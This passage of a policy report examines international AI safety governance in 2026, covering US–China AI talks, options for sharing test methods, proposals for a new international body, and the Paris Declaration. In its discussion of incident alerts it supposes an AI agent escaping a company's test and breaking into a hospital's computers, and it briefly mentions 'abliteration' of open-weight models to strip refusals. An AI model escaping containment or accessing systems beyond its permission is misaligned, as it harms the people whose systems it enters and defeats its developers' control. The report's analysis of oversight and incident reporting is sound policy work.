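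### The US–China talks

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The Chinese statement describes the same arrangements but calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and neither statement defines "incident".

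Testing appeared on the agenda later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi called for both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

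VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Without a text, nobody can tell whether "major" covers, for example, a cyberattack on a power station. The agreement also doesn't bring joint testing much closer, because the safety institutes don't test military systems for each other.

Press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention an exchange of testing practices or a formal session of the new dialogue. As of early December, it is unclear whether the November exchange took place as the two governments had announced.

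On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent therefore leads both the talks on AI safety and a department that is trying to slow China's progress in AI.

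In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he calls American laboratories' lead the country's "best protection" and its "shield" against foreign AI. A government that believes this might share a method for measuring danger, but it will not give a rival anything that could narrow that lead.

### What could rivals share?

The two governments could share a lot without giving away capabilities. The table sorts the main items by what a rival might gain from them.

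| Item | What a rival could gain | Prospect between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of incident | Almost nothing | Good, and the new channel needs them |
| Alerts about incidents | Knowledge that a company lost control of a system | Agreed in principle |
| Rules for logging, marking and reporting tests | Better tests of its own models | Good, since much of this is already public |
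| Results from open-weight models | Little, because it can run the test itself | Possible without a formal agreement |
| Elicitation and jailbreak techniques | More capability from its own models, or ways around the other side's safeguards | Poor |
| Chemical and biological test questions | Clues about how to make a weapon | Almost none |
| Working exploits | A means of attack | Almost none |
| Unreleased models | The capability itself | Almost none |

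Incident categories are the best place to begin. If an agent escaped from an American company's test and entered a hospital's computers in Guangzhou, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A prompt alert that names the affected system and confirms that the company has stopped the agent could prevent that mistake. Both sides must first agree that such an event requires an alert, who must receive it, and within how many hours.

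Even an alert can raise the problem of exploits, because the hospital would want to know which flaw the agent used in order to fix it. American officials might not want to reveal the flaw if their own hospitals run the same software or if their intelligence agencies use the flaw themselves. The channel could send an immediate warning, then a technical report once the software's maker has released a patch.

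American officials should soon have more incidents to report, because a new White House task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. If the task force's reporting form used the same categories as the channel with China, officials would not have to convert reports to different categories during a crisis.

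Test methods are also fairly safe to share. General advice, such as the Network's, is harmless, but a method for measuring uplift is more sensitive because it may draw on classified knowledge about attackers. The governments could share the design of an uplift study, including how to choose volunteers and a comparison group, but leave out the tasks.

### Should China be included from the start?

The best argument for including China in joint testing is that its models are already used almost everywhere. Tanner and colleagues report that several firms were combining Chinese and American models, or turning to Chinese ones where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Orders like the one to Anthropic give customers another reason to switch. An institute that works only with American developers will miss some of the models its country's hospitals and banks use.

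Bessent's warning about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use is also a reason to write test methods with China. Outsiders can test an open-weight model after its release, but by then they can't recall it. Only Chinese testers and developers can find the danger earlier, and they are more likely to use methods they helped write. Participants in the July dialogue also worried that the two countries might set separate standards for agents. Testers in third countries would then have to run their tests twice.

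The argument for starting with allies is that the Network's members have yet to agree on risk models, and China's entry would probably slow their work and make them less willing to discuss weaknesses they have found. If Washington hesitated to give new models to Britain, it would certainly not give them to a group with Chinese members.

But Britain's experience also weakens the case for relying on allies, because its alliance with the US did not protect the institute's access. A change of view in one White House office was apparently enough to suspend that access. Allied governments should agree on the rules for their own access before they expand the group that tests unreleased models.

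They could still include China in some work in the meantime. Secret tests could stay in the Network, while work on incident categories and published methods goes through ISO's AI committee, where the United States and China already have a vote each. The ISO work would leave out the most dangerous material, so neither country would learn from it what the other's next model can do. But it would make their public results easier to compare, and it could begin without a treaty.

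A modest first exercise would test two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese. The Chinese academy and a member of the Network, perhaps Singapore, would each run the same public benchmark on their own computers and publish every question on which their results differed. Neither side would have to reveal an exploit, share an unreleased model or supply computing power to the other. If they couldn't agree on those results, it would be too early to discuss recognising each other's tests of anything more dangerous.

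## Is a new international body needed?

One way to overcome the divisions between governments is to put AI safety under a single international body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares that idea with keeping a regime complex, a set of overlapping international institutions with no single authority above them. Its evidence comes from trade, the environment and other areas where governments have cooperated for decades.

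When they wrote, no government had a safety institute. Canada and France had recently proposed an international panel on AI, and the United States had vetoed it in the G7. Negotiators then took the plan to the OECD, where it became the Global Partnership on AI. American resistance to a new AI body therefore goes back at least seven years.

### Arguments for one body

The simplest argument against having many institutions is cost. Governments pay for several secretariats and send people to several sets of meetings, some of which small countries and civil society groups have to skip. In AI, each institution also has to hire machine learning experts, who are scarce and expensive.

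Separate institutions can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty was therefore promoting chemicals whose emissions climate negotiators wanted to cut. Governments took almost three decades to agree to correct this.

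A central body can also have more influence over governments. Cihon and colleagues point out that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. An AI body with similar standing could set binding minimum requirements, such as having two independent testers examine every frontier model before its release. It could also take charge when an AI agent breaks into computers in several countries, which neither the UN's scientific panel nor the Network has the authority to do.

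### Arguments against it

Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI negotiations to be especially hard, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than governments do.

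Governments may also have to choose between attracting many members and setting strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations to a minimum so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew, leaving the other countries with the weaker text.

With a single body, a company that wants softer rules has to lobby only one secretariat, and a public failure could put governments off trying again. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They concede that a regime complex has a similar weakness, since powerful companies and countries can afford to send people to every forum.

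Defenders of a regime complex would rather build stronger links between existing institutions, which would keep their separate jobs. Writing for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, Cameron Kerry and his co-authors argued for this approach under the name "network architecture". Britain and Canada did something like this in October 2026, without needing a new organisation. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), they agreed to work on interoperable security standards, hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

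Close allies can arrange this quickly, but such links are easy to break. G7 leaders ignored the Hiroshima framework less than three weeks after their ministers had welcomed its new version. Britain's institute lost access to some American models despite the two countries' alliance. Separate agreements can also grow into a central body, as trade agreements did, but the WTO opened only in 1995, almost half a century after the first tariff deal.

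Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the existing institutions' rules conflict, whether they try to work together and whether they fill gaps without being told to. By late 2026 there was some evidence of cooperation, since the Network had built its guidance on an American draft and ISO was adapting a Singaporean method. The institutions were slower to fill gaps, especially in testing agents and responding to incidents.

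Their most important warning is that the problem may be geopolitical rather than structural. If the United States doesn't want foreigners to test its companies' models, creating a new international body in Geneva won't change that.

### Nuclear inspectors and climate scientists

Supporters of a new AI body often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can weigh a country's plutonium and compare the result with its records, and the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. AI has no equivalent unit of danger, because what a model can do depends on its tools, settings and safeguards. A thief can also copy a model without anything going missing. Inspectors could count the specialised chips needed to train a model, but that would only roughly indicate how dangerous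 the model is.

The nuclear rules also treat countries unequally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. An AI treaty with a similar exemption for those two would leave out almost all the leading models. The IAEA can't punish anyone either. It reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

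Inspectors also missed a weapons programme that Iraq hid until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. The agency is still useful, because governments that distrust each other can at least argue from the same inspection reports.

The other common model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its scientists review published research, and governments approve the summary line by line. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention two years later. The UN's AI panel does a similar job but reports every year, while the IPCC takes about six or seven years to complete a full assessment.

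Climate scientists can use temperature records that anyone may check, but much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them, so the UN's AI panel can review only what developers and testers choose to publish. An AI body would need something like the IAEA's right of access before it could produce findings as well supported as the IPCC's. Even then, agreement on the facts wouldn't oblige anyone to act. Greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades after the first IPCC report.

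### The call by 20 countries and the Commission

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. Either another country had joined or Stanciuc counted Finland twice, since its president and prime minister both signed.

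The signatories want companies to develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

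The word "mandatory" is weaker than it sounds because the leaders address it to companies. A company can require its own staff to run a test, but only a government can require an unwilling company to run one. The Straits Times described the statement as a call for binding international oversight, but the leaders only ask governments to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency, testing regime or binding rule, and that it doesn't specify the thresholds.

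Supporters include Germany, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, along with five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The other five members did not sign, and neither did China or India.

The strongest opposition came from the US government. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Some sympathisers thought the call too vague. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

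### The UN framework and Singapore's convention

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed the call on the day it launched and repeated its request for an international institution. The same day, the UN panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. This could give the panel evidence that isn't in published research, but only if the companies and institutes agree to take part.

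In September Guterres also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, to build a global consensus. According to The Straits Times, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the October conference in Singapore that the framework was an example of how countries could oversee the sharing of incident reports, because "ad hoc arrangements" wouldn't be enough. A Secretary-General can't bind member states to such a framework, so its powers would depend on what they agreed.

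Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety during the same General Assembly. Such a treaty usually begins with general aims and regular meetings of its parties, who can add detailed protocols later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, but the Montreal Protocol followed about two and a half years later and set limits on specific chemicals. Climate negotiators took longer, finishing their convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and the protocol took effect only in 2005.

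This structure would meet some of Cihon and colleagues' objections to a central body, because they favour designs that governments can extend or renegotiate in parts. Negotiators could begin with a protocol on what counts as a serious incident and add one on pre-release testing once the institutes have better methods. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so Singapore could bring together many countries that use AI and still have no authority over the companies that build it.

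At the conference where Gill praised the Secretary-General's framework, Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, argued that "trusted and willing partners" should lead on AI security, rather than global institutions with their "slow-moving, bureaucratized deliberation". His criticism of their speed is fair, as the history of trade and climate talks shows. His alternative is less convincing because his own office had reportedly asked American companies a few weeks earlier to withhold their newest models from Britain's institute.

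### The scientists' letter

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower proposal, an international body to deal with AI models capable of hacking. According to CNA, the body would set standards for containing these models and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists thought should eventually become public.

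The letter asks developers to accept independent oversight and, at first, to "air-gap" frontier models (cut them off from outside networks). Organisations that build or test cyber-capable models should adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on formal oversight. The scientists argued that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough.

Countries could probably agree more easily on a narrow mandate, since they wouldn't have to settle what they mean by AI safety. But containment could make joint testing harder. Institutes often test a company's model over the internet, which an air gap would prevent. Their staff would have to travel to the company's site or give its employees tasks to run. A containment standard should therefore specify how outside testers can access the model.

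Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and don't show that AI threatens human existence. Even if he is right, the incidents are still a reason to want better containment, but a weaker reason to create an international body, because companies and national regulators could write and enforce an engineering standard themselves. A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had taken a similar view when she called the AI Act sufficient.

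### Who signed the Paris Declaration?

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, some in person and others by video. They included political leaders, researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The meeting ended with a declaration that governments and companies signed.

The official text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The French presidency named only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. The Canadian prime minister's office named the same six, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026).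 The three omitted countries took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may include participants that did not sign.

The Dutch list appears to be wrong about Japan. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that the government did not want to prejudge any approach, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). It is unclear whether Britain and Sierra Leone signed.

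Neither the United States nor China signed, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended for the American government. The list of participants included nobody from the EU's institutions, so the only Network member that can fine a frontier developer was missing. All of the six undisputed states except France had already signed the September call.

The main addition was the companies that signed. The Dutch text names Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds Japan's Sakana AI and four civil society groups. BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence matters for the planned industry standards body because the body's other two founders have now made promises in Paris that Google has not.

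### What does it promise?

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They "recognize the role" that the Network can play in making methods and results more comparable. This gives the Network some political support but no task, money or deadline.

The signatories make a firmer promise on publication. They "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could include benchmarking tools, red-teaming protocols and test results. That would help officials in small countries, who now have to search through company reports and institute websites. It would also let them see which tests a company left out.

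A standard format would make reports easier to read side by side, but it wouldn't make their scores comparable unless it also recorded the settings and marking method behind each one. The declaration also leaves open who would run the repository and who would decide that a finding is too sensitive to publish. If a company made that decision alone, it could keep an embarrassing result out of the repository.

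The text is weaker on independent testing than the September call. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives one evaluator two weeks with a model could plausibly say it complies. The drafters seem to have faced the choice between participation and strictness that Cihon and colleagues describe, and to have wanted to keep companies participating.

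In other commitments, the developers promise to set up mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". European law largely misses this period because the Commission's strongest powers apply to models on the market. The developers also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

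The signatories agree that governments and companies should classify incidents in the same way and share timely warnings about serious ones, but they don't agree to create anything new for this. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relies on the French presidency's account, says they will study creating a cooperation mechanism. The declaration commits them only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

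The text contains no timetable or penalties. Where it mentions compliance, it refers to standards that national authorities set or recognise, so it leaves enforcement to each country. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the statement but it would never work without regulators to follow it up. That may be too harsh on the repository, which could be useful without enforcement, but it is a fair criticism of the testing commitment.

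### How do the proposals compare?

The table compares the proposals on three weaknesses of international AI safety work: different testers' results aren't comparable, nobody has to use them, and nobody can enforce a rule across borders.

| Proposal | Incomparable tests | Unused findings | Missing enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Asks governments to coordinate standards, which a new institution might later set | The institution could convene states when a model crosses a threshold | Asks for mandatory tests without saying who would require them |
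| Guterres's framework | Seeks agreement on managing risk | Could oversee the sharing of incident reports | Needs the consent of member states |
| Singapore's convention | Could leave methods to a later protocol | Could require the parties to meet and respond | Would bind only countries that ratify it |
| Scientists' letter | Covers containment rather than test methods | A registry that eventually becomes public | Wants oversight beyond voluntary promises, with powers still to be settled |
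| Paris Declaration | A common framework and reporting format | A public repository | Left to national authorities |

Only the September call and the convention offer a way to make governments respond to a finding. If an institution had to convene states whenever a model crossed a threshold, governments would at least have to discuss the finding. But they would first have to agree on the threshold and how to test for it. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration sets any red lines.

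Several governments also promote the forum where they have the most influence. France hosted the Paris meeting, Japan said there that it would urge others to use the Hiroshima process, and Britain wants to broker an agreement through its G20 presidency in 2027. Japan also hopes to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. Cihon and colleagues call this "forum shopping". It can help an idea progress after it has stalled elsewhere, but it also lets a government support AI safety in one forum while avoiding commitments in another.

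### Which jobs need a new body?

Making tests comparable does not require a new international body. The Network and ISO already have the people and some of the methods, and a new secretariat would have to recruit from the same institutes. The signatories in Paris could do more by paying two institutes to repeat each other's tests and put the results for each question in the repository.

Enforcement needs more power than the existing forums have, but a new body would get that power only from governments. Without the United States and China, it would have no power over a model built in either country until the developer offered it abroad. The countries behind the September call could instead each require the same independent test before a model goes on sale in their markets. Cihon and colleagues discuss a similar "critical mass" approach, in which willing countries begin without waiting for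 everyone. Developers might release their models late in those markets or not at all, so the group would have to be large enough that developers wanted to sell there. A test before sale also wouldn't prevent an accident during training.

Incident reporting is the best argument for a new international body. If the 20 countries and the Commission each kept a separate channel with every other member, they would need 210 channels (21 × 20 ÷ 2), compared with 21 if they all reported to a central office. One office could also use a single set of categories and notice when three countries were reporting the same escaped agent. It would need staff on duty at night and an agreed list of contacts, but no power to license models or judge whether they were safe.

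Such an office could be part of a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Karadeglija reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has discussed the idea of this board with other leaders. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 and Carney used to chair. That board coordinates national regulators but has no legal power over them. The G20 includes both the United States and China, the two countries whose reports would matter most, so Britain could use its G20 presidency to propose an AI version to them.

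American officials would probably object to a body that regulates AI, but they have already agreed to an incident channel with China and might accept an office that only passes on warnings. Governments could give the office a five-year term, after which it would close unless they voted to keep it. If companies and governments had sent it nothing useful by then, nobody would have to negotiate its abolition.
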